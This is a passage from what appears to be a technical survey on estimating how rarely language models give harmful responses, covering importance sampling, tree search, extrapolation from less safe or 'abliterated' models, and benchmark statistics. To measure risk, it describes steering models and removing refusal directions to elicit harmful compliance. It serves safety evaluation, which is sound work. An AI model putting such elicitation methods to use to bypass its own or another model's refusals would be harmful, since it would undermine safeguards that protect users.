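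Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, reran the method of Angell and colleagues and got much lower values. They used Llama-3.1-8B, StrongREJECT prompts and a budget of 1,024 samples, with 10,000 plain samples as the reference:

| Category | Reference | Average estimate over 5 runs | Harmful share of the proposal's responses | ESS |
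|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.34% | 5.9 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 1.88% | 4.7 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.39% | 1.0 |

The errors range from 31% to 129% of the reference. However, something seems to have gone wrong with the proposals, because in two of the three categories the proposal was harmful less often than the model under test. Plain sampling with the same budget would have produced about 27 harmful responses in the disinformation category, all with equal weight. Liu and colleagues were also testing a competing method of their own. The rerun shows that importance sampling can fail badly with a poor proposal, but it is weak evidence about how importance sampling performs with a well-tuned one.

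Their other experiment is more worrying, because the proposal looked excellent but did no better than sampling from the original model. The experiment estimated how often TinyStories-33M, a tiny model that writes children's stories, continues a story in a toxic way, for which the reference probability was 0.0000124. The proposal's stories were toxic 45% of the time, and with equal weights, 14,336 samples would have given a relative standard deviation of about 1%. Instead, the standard deviation of the estimates over 40 runs was 0.000037, three times the reference probability. Plain sampling with the same budget would have had a standard deviation of about 0.000029.

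Changing the judge can also make a good proposal unreliable. In a third test, Liu and colleagues tuned the proposal for a strict definition of toxicity, and the estimate was within 3.2% of the reference. When they applied a looser definition to the same samples, the estimate was 58% too low. The proposal had concentrated on strictly toxic stories, so it rarely produced the milder ones that now counted. An evaluator who lowers a StrongREJECT cut-off from 0.75 to 0.5 after sampling would face the same risk and should build a new proposal.

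### The largest weight and the required sample size

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, argue against judging convergence by the variance of the sampled terms. They prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every problem, at which the estimated variance will probably be below the tolerance. Some problems need far more samples than that, so the test will pass runs that haven't converged. The sample sizes in the proof are too large to arise in practice (around 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1), but they also give a simple coin-flip example where the estimated standard deviation stays small while the actual error doesn't.

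They suggest dividing the largest weight by the sum of all weights. If this share, averaged over repeated runs, is below a threshold such as 1%, the sample is probably large enough. A large share means the estimate depends on one or two draws.

They also give a case in which their test fails. The proposal picks a number from 1 to N with equal probability, while the target distribution puts just over half of its probability on N. Until the sample includes N, every weight is ½, the largest share is tiny and the estimate is half the true value. The late-compliance example has the same structure. A typical run has 100 harmful responses with equal weights, so the ESS is 100 and the largest share is 1%, which are the best possible values for 100 weights.

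Their main result concerns the number of samples. For a rare event, it is roughly e^D, where D is the divergence D(q*, q) that the cross-entropy method minimizes. If the proposal is the model under test itself, e^D is 1/p, which agrees with plain sampling. In the successful example, e^D is 5. (This is the point at which estimates start to be reasonable, and a precise one takes more.)

The rule works when ln[q*(y)/q(y)] is about the same for most harmful responses. But in the late-compliance example, the ratio q*/q, which equals w/p, is 2.5 for immediate compliance and 500,000 for late compliance. Averaging the logarithms gives an e^D of about 1,100, but a run of 1,100 samples would miss late compliance 99.9% of the time. Chatterjee and Diaconis allow for this by widening the threshold when the logarithms vary a lot. Beh and colleagues give an exact condition, which is that n must be much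 larger than w/p for nearly all the harmful responses the original model would give. In this example, half of those responses have a ratio of 500,000, so the test needs well over 500,000 samples.

This condition suggests a check that the usual diagnostics can't replace, which is to compute the importance weights, under the proposal, of any harmful responses that plain sampling has already produced. These responses come from the original model, so they include late compliance at its true rate. With ten of them, the chance that at least one has a weight of 50 is 99.9%. The 10,000-sample runs of Angell and colleagues would supply enough harmful responses for this check on many prompts.

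### What supports an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹²

The smallest nonzero estimate in the paraphrase table from Angell and colleagues was 1 in 200 billion (5 × 10⁻¹²), for Phi-4. Brute-force sampling could not confirm it, because showing even that p is below 10⁻¹¹ would take about 300 billion plain samples without a harmful response.

If the estimate came from 500 samples, the weights of all the harmful responses in the sample added up to just 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. So the proposal found harmful responses, but Phi-4 itself would almost never give them. Phi-4 may still have other, more likely ways of answering harmfully that the proposal missed. In the late-compliance example, the missed responses made up half of p, but they could just as well make up 99.99% of it.

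The estimate can't be negative and its average is p, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20p in at most 5% of runs. One twentieth of the estimate, 2.5 × 10⁻¹³, is therefore a 95% lower bound on p. There is no similar limit on how far the estimate can fall below p, so a high estimate is more trustworthy than a low one. A high estimate is also easy to check with plain sampling.

This is the wrong direction for a safety claim, which needs an upper bound. Suppose the evaluator draws a tenth of the responses from the original model and the rest from the altered one. In the worst case, the altered model never gives the harmful responses that the original model would give, so only the samples from the original model can reveal them. Out of 500 samples, about 50 come from the original model. If all 50 are harmless, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a harmful response is 5.8%. A tighter upper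 bound from the same 500 samples requires an assumption about which harmful responses the altered model can give.

Some evidence shows that importance sampling can work at very low probabilities. Yang and colleagues trained altered copies of two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, and tested them on more than 300 events with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹. They chose events, such as the appearance of particular tokens, whose probabilities they could estimate reliably by other means. With 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error for GPT-2 events below 10⁻⁷ averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That is impressive for so few samples, but they built the proposal differently, and "contains this token" is a much simpler event than "helps a malicious user".

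The figure of 5 × 10⁻¹² is best read as a sign that sampling from this proposal found no likely route to harm. It would be more convincing if proposals built in different ways gave similar estimates, because they are less likely to miss the same responses. Angell and colleagues list prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives to steering.

### Model access, reasoning and conversations

The method requires the model's parameters, because steering changes its internal activations. Developers have the parameters of their own models, but outside evaluators have them only for open models. Angell and colleagues suggest that future methods could need only the ability to write the start of the model's response and access to its token probabilities, both of which some interfaces might offer.

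They tested only single prompts and models that answer without a reasoning phase. The formula is the same for a reasoning model, but the weight has to cover the reasoning as well as the answer, even if the judge reads only the answer. Long reasoning could make the weights very uneven. Suppose the logarithm of the probability ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.05. By the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, this multiplies the required sample size by about 1.1 over 100 tokens and by about 270,000 over 10,000 tokens. Switching back to the original model early would avoid most of this increase, but only if the first few tokens of the reasoning strongly influence whether the answer is harmful.

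In a conversation, the weight is the product of the weights of the model's turns. The user's turns cancel if the same simulated user talks to both models. The result then estimates the probability of harm in conversations with that simulated user, and it will be wrong for real users to the extent that they behave differently. Angell and colleagues give formulas for both extensions but no experiments.

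## Tree search, extrapolation and other rare-event methods

An importance-sampling estimate can miss most of the harm probability p, and the data may not show it. The methods in this section deal with rare harm differently. Tree search gives a proven bound. Some of the other methods give estimates that are right on average or in the long run, and the rest extend a trend beyond the measured range.

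### Tree search

The possible responses to a prompt form a tree. The root is the empty response, each branch adds one token, and each path from the root to a leaf is a complete response. Multiplying the token probabilities on the path to a node gives the total probability of all responses that begin with those tokens.

Nazeri and colleagues search this tree for harmful text. They assume that a harmful response stays harmful however it continues, so when the judge labels a partial response harmful, the search can add the whole probability of its node to a running total and leave that branch.

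As an invented example, suppose the search finds two harmful partial responses. One opens with compliance and has a probability of 0.0006, and the other opens with a refusal and has a probability of 0.00001. Neither is the beginning of the other, so adding their probabilities counts no response twice, and p is at least 0.00061. Exploring more branches can raise this lower bound but never reduce it. Given the judge's labels, the bound is certain to hold, whereas the lower end of a Clopper-Pearson interval has some chance of being above p.

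The search has to choose which branches to explore:

1. Draw 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt from an unrestricted model. The difference between the average internal activations for the two groups gives a "harmful direction".
2. Score each unexplored node. The score is high if the node's text is probable and the model's activations on it point in the harmful direction.
3. Take the node with the highest score and generate its 10 or 20 most likely next tokens. Judge each of the longer texts, add the probabilities of the harmful ones to the total, and keep the others for later.
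4. After half the budget, stop branching. Take the best remaining nodes and extend each with its single most likely token at every step, until the text becomes harmful or reaches the length limit.

If the harmful direction is wrong, the search wastes its budget on the wrong branches, but the bound remains valid.

The proof needs two conditions. The first is that later text can't undo harm. This always holds for a judge that looks for forbidden words, but a judge that reads the whole response might flag a compliant opening and then clear the complete text. The total could then exceed p, so with such a judge the evaluator should count only complete responses. The second condition is that the token probabilities are the ones the system samples from. The published algorithm uses the probabilities after top-k truncation, which raises the probabilities of the tokens it keeps, so the bound applies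 to a system with the same top-k setting. For a system that samples from all tokens, the evaluator would have to add up the untruncated probabilities of the same paths.

### What the search found with 1,000 tokens

Nazeri and colleagues ran seven experiments with Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each used one prompt, five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, and a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per setting. In five of the experiments, plain sampling found no harmful responses at any temperature, so its lower bound was zero. Its upper bound was between about 4% and 28%. The search gave a positive lower bound in nearly every setting of these five experiments, but these bounds ranged from about 10⁻³⁹ to 10⁻⁶.

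The upper bounds are high because a budget of 1,000 tokens produces few responses. Inverting the Clopper-Pearson formula gives about 11 responses for a bound of 28% and about 95 for a bound of 4%. The search also uses more compute than its budget suggests, because expanding a node counts as one token but scoring its 10 or 20 children takes a pass through the model for each.

Much of the variation comes from temperature. If a harmful path depends on a few unlikely tokens, the formula for two competing tokens says that lowering the temperature to T raises the path's probability to roughly the power 1/T. One of the Llama 3.1 8B experiments fits this closely:

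| Temperature T | Lower bound from the search | Bound at temperature 1.0, raised to the power 1/T |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.8 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.6 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.4 | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 0.2 | 2.9 × 10⁻³³ | 5.6 × 10⁻³⁴ |

The search probably found similar paths at every temperature. Other experiments don't follow the pattern. For one prompt, the bound was more than 70 times higher at temperature 0.4 than at 1.0.

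An evaluator doesn't have to repeat the search for each temperature, because the stored logits of a harmful path give its probability at any temperature. The sum of these probabilities over the paths found is a sound lower bound at that temperature. This would have helped in the same Llama 3.1 8B experiment with k set to 10 instead of 20, where the bound at temperature 1.0 was only 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷. The bounds for the two values of k differ by ten orders of magnitude, which shows how much the result can depend on whether the search reaches one particular token.

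### The gap between the bounds

For Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1.0, the search and plain sampling together place p between 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 5.2%, a range of more than 100,000-fold. More clean samples would lower the upper end.

The tree can also provide an upper bound, which is 1 minus the total probability of all complete responses that the judge has labeled harmless. This bound is usually too high to be useful. If a model gives the same one-line refusal 60% of the time, the bound is 40% after the judge labels that refusal harmless. Lowering it to 0.1% would require judging nearly all of the model's other responses, most of which have a tiny probability.

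The lower bound from tree search can be far too low when harm is spread over many responses. In the remaining two experiments, both with Llama 3.1 8B, plain sampling found harmful responses at the higher temperatures. In one of them, about 10% of roughly 40 responses were harmful at temperature 1.0, and the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval was 2.7%. The search gave a lower bound of only 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, probably because the model wrote a long and variable introduction before the harmful part. Each harmful response then has a tiny probability, and the search can add up only a few of the trillions that make up the 10%.

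Because the search gives only a lower bound on p, a low value is not evidence of safety, and ranking models by their bounds would be a mistake. A high value does establish that p is at least that high, under the judge's definition of harm. If p is at least 6 × 10⁻⁷ and people send the prompt ten million times, the developer should expect at least six harmful responses.

Combining tree search with sampling would often give a much better bound. In one experiment, the search found an odd, improbable token after which the model answered harmfully. The search gives the exact probability of such an opening, and sampling can estimate how often harm follows it. If the opening has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and 40 of 100 sampled continuations are harmful, the 95% Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the share of harmful continuations is about 32%, so p is at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁷. This bound holds with 95% confidence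 rather than certainty, but it covers all the continuations, not only those the search visited.

The way these experiments judged harm is a further reason for caution. Most counted a response as harmful if it contained a word from a short list. In one experiment, the list included everyday words such as "fire" and "tunnel", which could appear in a refusal. In two others, it contained the names of three software tools, at least one of which also has ordinary uses. Word lists suit the mathematics because a word stays in the response once the model has written it, but a bound on the probability of a listed word is weak evidence of how often the model gives real help with a crime.

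### Extrapolation from a less safe version of the model

Developers often have less safe versions of a model, such as one from before safety training. Path extrapolation uses such a version to predict the harm probability of the original. At every token, both models compute their logits, and the software mixes them:

mixed logit = β × original logit + (1 − β) × less safe logit

The responses come from the less safe model at β = 0 and from the original model at β = 1. The evaluator measures the share of harmful responses at values of β where harm is common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of that share, and extends the line to β = 1.

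The earlier formula for two competing opening tokens shows why the line might be straight. Mixing the logits makes the refusal token's lead, g, change linearly with β. At temperature 1, when compliance is rare, the logarithm of the probability of compliance is close to −g, so it also changes linearly. The curve flattens as compliance nears 100%, so the method fits the line only to shares below 50%.

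Suppose g is −2 in the less safe model and 14 in the original. Compliance is then 12% at β = 0.25 and 0.25% at β = 0.5. A line through the logarithms of these two rates predicts 1.06 in a million at β = 1, while the true rate is 0.83 in a million.

A test of the method used Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" copy, which lacks the internal direction that drives refusals. The prompts were those of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, with which the original model had never complied in 100 responses. The task was to tell which of them would get at least one compliant answer in 100,000. GPT-5.4-mini judged the responses, and the procedure ran as follows:

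1. Start at β = 0.95 and move down in steps of 0.05, with 10 responses per step, until at least half of them comply.
2. Move back up with more responses per step (between 13 and 100), and stop at the first step where none comply.
3. Fit the line and extend it to β = 1.

Path extrapolation did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses. It also beat importance sampling, but that comparison used the abliterated model as the proposal distribution, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used.

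The measure of success was the chance that a prompt with a compliant answer gets a higher estimate than a prompt without one. This depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too low. The 30-fold saving is therefore good evidence that the method can find the riskier prompts, but not that it can measure p. With 100 responses per step, the smallest possible nonzero share is 1%, so a prediction of 10⁻⁵ extends the line over three more powers of ten. The stopping rule also adds some bias, because at a step where the true share is 0.25%, 22% of runs will produce at least one compliant response and record a share of 1% or more.

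The method has two acknowledged limits. It needs a related model that misbehaves more often, and the straight line was observed for these two models and may not hold for others. The line can fail when a model complies late, after first refusing. If the model in the two-token example also had a 1 in 100,000 chance, at every β, of opening with a refusal and then giving the information, the measurements at β = 0.25 and 0.5 would hardly change. The prediction would still be about one in a million, but p would be about eleven in a million. Importance sampling has the same weakness.

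### Rare outputs over random prompts

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton estimate the probability that a random prompt makes a chosen token the model's most likely next token. For a single fixed prompt, that probability is either 0 or 1, so their estimates can't be used as estimates of p. Their work is relevant here because it compares sampling with extrapolation on events whose probabilities they had measured by other means.

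The experiments used tiny models, with one, two or four layers, and eight simple distributions of prompts, such as random strings of English words or of Python code, in which every token is independent of the others. The true probabilities came from running about 4.3 billion random prompts for each distribution and model, and up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ were then chosen as targets. Each method could use about 65,000 prompts, too few for plain sampling to find most of the targets even once.

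Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling over prompts. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling uses the model's gradients to measure how each prompt token affects the target's logit, and samples tokens that raise it more often. It treats the positions as independent. Metropolis-Hastings Importance Sampling scores the prompt as a whole, so it can exploit combinations of tokens. It takes a random walk through prompts, replacing one token at a time and favoring prompts with a high target logit. Both methods then reweight their results to correct for the changed sampling probabilities.

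The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations on ordinary random prompts, so they work even if none of those prompts produces the rare event. Gaussian Logit Difference, a simple baseline, treats the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit as normally distributed and computes the probability that the gap closes. Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits each final activation into a component along one important direction and a remainder. It assumes that the two parts are independent, so it can combine every component with every remainder. With 65,000 prompts, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of them that produce the target token. If both parts contribute equally to an event of probability p, the method needs about 1/√p samples, while plain sampling needs 1/p. For p = 10⁻⁸, that is 10,000 samples instead of 100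 million.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate. A loss of 1.5 means the estimate is about 4 times too low or 11 times too high.

| Average loss | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
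| Independent Token Gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis-Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best for every model size. The gradient method got worse as the models grew, and Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. The results somewhat overstate how well all the methods work, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each set of estimates with a correction fitted to the known probabilities of other target tokens. An evaluator facing a new event has no known probabilities with which to fit a correction.

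Quadratic Logit Decomposition also stopped improving with more samples and remained worse than importance sampling. This suggests that most of its error comes from its independence assumption, which more samples cannot correct.

Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation, because importance sampling can't work if nobody can find an example of the event. They imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. It is unknown whether real harmful behavior is ever that hard to find. Their experiments are weak evidence either way, because they used single tokens and tiny models.

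### Rewriting a response step by step

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, return to a fixed prompt and random responses. They borrow a method from statistical physics that moves gradually from ordinary responses to unusual ones. It needs a score s that is higher the closer a response comes to the rare event. Starting from any response, the method repeats two steps:

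1. Cut the current response at a random point and let the model write a new ending.
2. Accept the new response with probability e^(λ × (new score − old score)), or with certainty if the score has risen. Otherwise keep the old one.

Each step of the chain depends only on the current response, so it is a Markov chain. λ sets how strongly the chain is biased toward responses with high scores s(y). In the long run, the chain visits each response y with probability proportional to P(y) × e^(λs(y)).

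Weighting each visited response by e^(−λs(y)) recovers its probability under the original model, up to a constant. That constant is the average of e^(λs(y)) over the model's ordinary responses, which is hard to estimate when λ is large. Dorman and colleagues therefore run chains at ten increasing values of λ. Chains with similar values visit many of the same kinds of response, and this overlap lets them solve for all the constants together. The estimate is biased for chains of limited length, but it approaches the true value as the chains get longer.

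This procedure doesn't use the model's token probabilities, because they cancel when the model writes the new endings. Dorman and colleagues conclude that outside researchers could apply it through an ordinary interface. But the interface would have to let them supply the start of a response, because each step continues a partly written one.

Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, an even smaller relative of the story-writing model that Liu and colleagues used. They estimated how often it continues a children's story with text that a standard readability formula rates as very hard to read. Plain sampling and the Markov chain method each had a budget of more than 400 million tokens. The chains reached scores at which plain sampling had no responses, and could estimate probability densities several orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could. But doubling the length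 of the chains changed some of the lowest estimates by nearly 100%, so Dorman and colleagues regard those as probably correct only to the order of magnitude. In some of the extreme responses, the model unexpectedly repeated a single syllable dozens of times. The formula rates this nonsense as hard to read, and the model gave it a fairly high probability.

Readability changes gradually, so its score can guide the chain towards the event. If responses are only labelled harmful or harmless, every refusal scores 0, and the score can't guide the chain until it happens to reach a harmful response. Dorman and colleagues say that rare yes-or-no properties will need a smoother substitute score that correlates with them.

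Yang and colleagues tested the method on the appearance of particular tokens, where they knew the true probabilities. It was accurate for moderately rare events but never found an event with a probability below about 10⁻⁵. They suspect that small changes to one response rarely reach isolated groups of other responses. They gave the method 1.38 times the compute that one of their own estimates takes, including training. Going by their compute figures for ten-token outputs, that is enough for roughly 95,000 plain samples, which would contain an event with a probability of 10⁻⁵ about once. The chain may therefore have been no better than plain sampling on these events, but Yang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method.

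### Growing and selecting a population of responses

Sequential Monte Carlo generates many responses side by side and selects among them while they are still incomplete. It relies on a function ψ that guesses, for any partial response, how likely it is to end in harm. By definition, ψ is 1 for the empty response, and for a complete response it equals the judge's label, 1 or 0. At each step:

1. The model adds one token to every partial response.
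2. Each partial response gets the weight ψ(after the new token)/ψ(before it).
3. The software records the average weight and then draws a new population, in which responses with high weights tend to appear several times and those with low weights tend to disappear.

The estimate of p is the product of all the average weights. Without selection, the weights of a single response multiply to ψ(complete)/ψ(empty), because the intermediate terms cancel. This ratio is the judge's label, so the method reduces to plain sampling. Selection shifts sampling toward promising beginnings, and the average weights correct for that shift. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if ψ is a poor guess, as long as ψ is above zero wherever harm is still possible.

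A poor ψ makes the estimate unreliable in the same way that a poor proposal does in importance sampling. If ψ assigns too low a value to partial responses that begin with a refusal, most runs will miss the responses that refuse at first and comply later.

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) develops a version for language models in which ψ, the "twist", is a trained function. Nazeri and colleagues describe it as a more efficient way to explore rare harmful responses. Yang and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because training the twist, like the cross-entropy search for a proposal, requires examples of the event. This objection is strongest for behavior that no available model shows. For ordinary harmful requests, an evaluator could collect examples from a model without safety training, as Nazeri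 and colleagues did for their search direction, but ψ might then learn only that model's ways of complying.

Multilevel splitting selects among complete samples and breaks one rare event into a series of more likely ones. For example, harm might mean a score above 6, with each whole number from 1 to 6 as a level. The evaluator draws 1,000 samples, and 10% score above 1. The evaluator copies those 100 to make a new set of 1,000, then alters the copies with a Markov chain that keeps every score above 1. If 10% of the new set scores above 2, and the same fraction passes each later level up to 6, the estimated probability of harm is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

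With independent samples at each level, the relative variance of the estimate would be about 6 × 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.054, and the relative standard deviation about 23%. Plain sampling needs around 18 million samples for the same precision, compared with 6,000 here plus the computation for the Markov chain steps. In practice the samples are partly copies of one another, so the real error is larger.

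Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used this method to estimate how often random inputs make a computer vision model fail. The method suits images because slight changes to an image change the model's scores smoothly. Responses from a language model are harder to divide into levels. The StrongREJECT grader has five possible scores, but if nearly all responses are flat refusals with a score of 0, a score of even 0.25 may be almost as rare as a harmful response.

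### The methods compared

| Method | What it needs | What it gives | Evidence on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Model parameters; a judge for which harm can't be undone | Sound lower bound on p | Positive bounds from 1,000 tokens, but far below the observed rate in two of seven experiments |
| Path extrapolation | Logits of the model and of a less safe version | Extrapolation to p | Ranked harmful requests for Qwen 3 4B with up to 30 times fewer responses |
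| Importance sampling over prompts | Model parameters; a distribution of prompts | Weighted estimate of a different quantity, unbiased for the gradient version | Lowest average losses for events of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ in tiny models |
| Activation extrapolation | Activations or logits on random prompts | Extrapolation to the same quantity | Better than a constant guess, worse than importance sampling |
| Markov chain with reweighting | A gradual score; the ability to continue a partial response | Estimate of p that improves with longer chains | Reached rare readability scores in TinyStories-8M; no hits below about 10⁻⁵ in the test by Yang and colleagues |
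| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Token-by-token control; examples of harm for training | Unbiased estimate of p | Zhao and colleagues steered models towards chosen kinds of output |
| Multilevel splitting | A gradual score; a way to alter samples slightly | Estimate of p, unbiased if the levels are fixed in advance | Webb and colleagues tested it on computer vision instead |

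## Averaging over the prompts of a benchmark

The methods so far estimate the harm probability of one prompt. A safety benchmark has K prompts, each with its own harm probability p_i, and evaluators usually combine these probabilities into a single statistic. The number of samples each prompt needs depends on which statistic they want.

### Mean risk, dangerous prompts and the worst prompt

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, summarize a benchmark in three ways. In terms of harm, they are:

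- mean risk, the average of the p_i
- the number or share of prompts with a p_i above some threshold
- the harm probability of the worst prompt, which is the largest p_i

The hypothetical Models A and B from the start both have a mean risk of 1%, because A always complies with one prompt in 100 and B complies with every prompt 1% of the time. But the harm probability of the worst prompt is 100% for A and 1% for B. With a threshold of 5%, one prompt in 100 is dangerous for A and none are for B. Mean risk is the natural summary for predicting total harm if people use all the prompts equally often. The worst prompt matters more if someone is looking for a weakness.

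Mean risk is also the easiest to estimate. The average of the observed rates x_i/n is unbiased even with one sample per prompt. The other two summaries can be badly wrong when n is small. Suppose all 300 prompts of a benchmark have a harm probability of 1% and each gets 10 samples. About 29 prompts will produce at least one harmful response, so their observed rates will be at least 10% and they will seem to exceed the 5% threshold. There is also a 72% chance that some prompt produces two or more harmful responses, which would make the worst prompt look at least 20 times as dangerous as it is.

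### When prompts have different numbers of samples

Pooling divides the total number of harmful responses by the total number of responses. Averaging computes the fraction of harmful responses, x_i/n_i, for each prompt and then takes the mean over prompts. The results are the same if every prompt has the same number of samples. Otherwise, pooling gives more weight to prompts with more samples.

For example, suppose 299 prompts get 10 samples each and produce no harmful responses, while one suspicious prompt gets 1,000 samples and produces 200. The pooled rate is 200/3,990, or 5.0%, but it does not estimate mean risk. The average of the per-prompt rates does, and it is 0.2/300, or 0.07%.

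To save money, evaluators often sample some prompts more than others. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) recommends Neyman allocation, which samples each prompt in proportion to the standard deviation of its results. Evaluators estimate the standard deviations from a small first round of samples. Kher and colleagues sample one response at a time, each from the prompt expected to most reduce the uncertainty about how many prompts exceed the threshold. On two benchmarks for AI agents, this took 43–44% fewer responses than equal sampling. It had little advantage on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, because GPT-4o mini responded to nearly all of them the same way.

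The two-round version can underestimate the mean risk when harm is rare. A prompt with no harmful responses in the first round has an estimated standard deviation of zero, so it gets no more samples. Suppose every prompt has a harm probability of 1%, the first round has 10 samples, and only the prompts that produced harm get 1,000 more. About 90% of prompts stay at an observed rate of zero, while the observed rates of the others fall to about 1% with the extra samples. The average of the per-prompt rates is then about 0.1%, a tenth of the true mean risk. An evaluator can avoid this by giving every prompt at least a few samples in the second round and averaging only the second-round rates.

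### The variance of mean risk

Suppose the evaluator draws K prompts at random from a large population and samples n responses to each. The estimated mean risk will vary with both the prompts drawn and the responses sampled for those prompts.

For one random prompt, the law of total variance separates these effects. The variance of the observed rate x_i/n is the variance of its expected value, p_i, plus the average of its variance for a given prompt, p_i(1 − p_i)/n. Averaging over K independent prompts divides both parts by K:

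variance of the estimated mean risk = V/K + W/(Kn)

Here V is the variance of p_i over the population of prompts, and W is the average of p_i(1 − p_i).

Adding prompts shrinks both parts of the variance, but adding samples per prompt shrinks only the W part. For a fixed total of T = Kn responses, the variance is (nV + W)/T, which is smallest at n = 1. So when estimating mean risk, sampling a new prompt reduces the variance more than sampling an old one again.

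The table shows the difference for 3,000 responses and two invented populations, each with a mean risk of about 0.6%. In the uneven population, 1% of prompts have a harm probability of 50% and the rest have 0.1%.

| Prompts × samples | Standard deviation, all prompts alike | Standard deviation, uneven population |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 × 1 | 0.14 points | 0.14 points |
| 300 × 10 | 0.14 points | 0.31 points |
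| 30 × 100 | 0.14 points | 0.91 points |

With 30 prompts, the standard deviation of the estimate in the uneven population is larger than the mean risk. Most sets of 30 prompts contain none of the dangerous ones, and taking more samples per prompt cannot reveal the risk from the prompts left out.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same two-part variance for language model benchmarks in general. In his example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. A second answer to each question reduces the variance by a third, six answers reduce it by five ninths, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. He suggests stopping once W/n is much smaller than V. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) also concludes that one response per prompt is best, but for a different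 quantity that averages over prompts and responses.

Safety benchmarks are often too small for this advice. Beyer and colleagues report that common jailbreak datasets have 100 to 500 prompts and that some papers use as few as 40. If a model always gives the same response to a given prompt and fails on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its failure rate on similar prompts is 41.7% to 58.3%.

### When more samples per prompt are better

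The preference for new prompts assumes that adding a prompt uses no budget beyond its responses. If writing and checking a prompt uses as much of the budget as c responses, the best number of samples per prompt is √(cW/V). In the uneven population above, W/V is about 1.4, so if c is 1,000, each prompt should get about 38 samples.

A second exception arises when the evaluator wants the mean risk of the benchmark itself rather than of a wider population. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) works out the variance for a random subset of a fixed benchmark. If the test uses K of the benchmark's K₀ prompts, the part of the variance due to the choice of prompts is multiplied by 1 − K/K₀. This factor is zero when the test includes every prompt, and then only more samples per prompt can improve the estimate.

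Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, ran into this limit when comparing ways to allocate a fixed number of model calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan based on the measured sources of variance. That plan added new questions first, then repeated them in other wordings once they ran out. When more calls were available, its error was about half that of a test that used every question once. Safety evaluators should be careful about adding reworded prompts, because a reworded prompt can have a very different harm probability, and averaging over wordings changes what the test measures.

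The preference for new prompts over repeated samples also doesn't apply when estimating the share of dangerous prompts or looking for the worst prompt. With one sample per prompt, the number of harmful responses has exactly the same distribution in the table's two populations, so no analysis could distinguish the populations. Finding dangerous prompts requires sampling each prompt repeatedly.

### Clustered standard errors

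The standard error is the estimated standard deviation of an estimate. The simplest formula for 3,000 responses treats them as 3,000 independent observations of the population. Miller warns against this when several responses belong to the same question, because they tend to be alike. Clustered standard errors, which he takes from the social sciences, allow for the similarity. Write m for the overall rate of harmful responses and H_ij for the label (1 or 0) of response j to prompt i. The formula is

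SE² = (1/(Kn)²) × the sum over prompts i of [the sum over j of (H_ij − m)]²

Squaring each prompt's total keeps the products of deviations for different responses to that prompt. If the responses are alike, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products tend to cancel and the result is close to the simple formula. With equal numbers of samples the formula reduces to

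SE = (1/K) × √(the sum over prompts of (x_i/n − m)²)

An evaluator can therefore compute one rate per prompt and treat these K rates as the data.

Suppose a model gives 10 responses to each of 300 prompts, and 60 of the 3,000 responses are harmful. The simple standard error is 0.26 percentage points. The clustered standard error is 0.81 points if all 60 come from six prompts that the model answered harmfully every time, and 0.23 points if they come from 60 different prompts.

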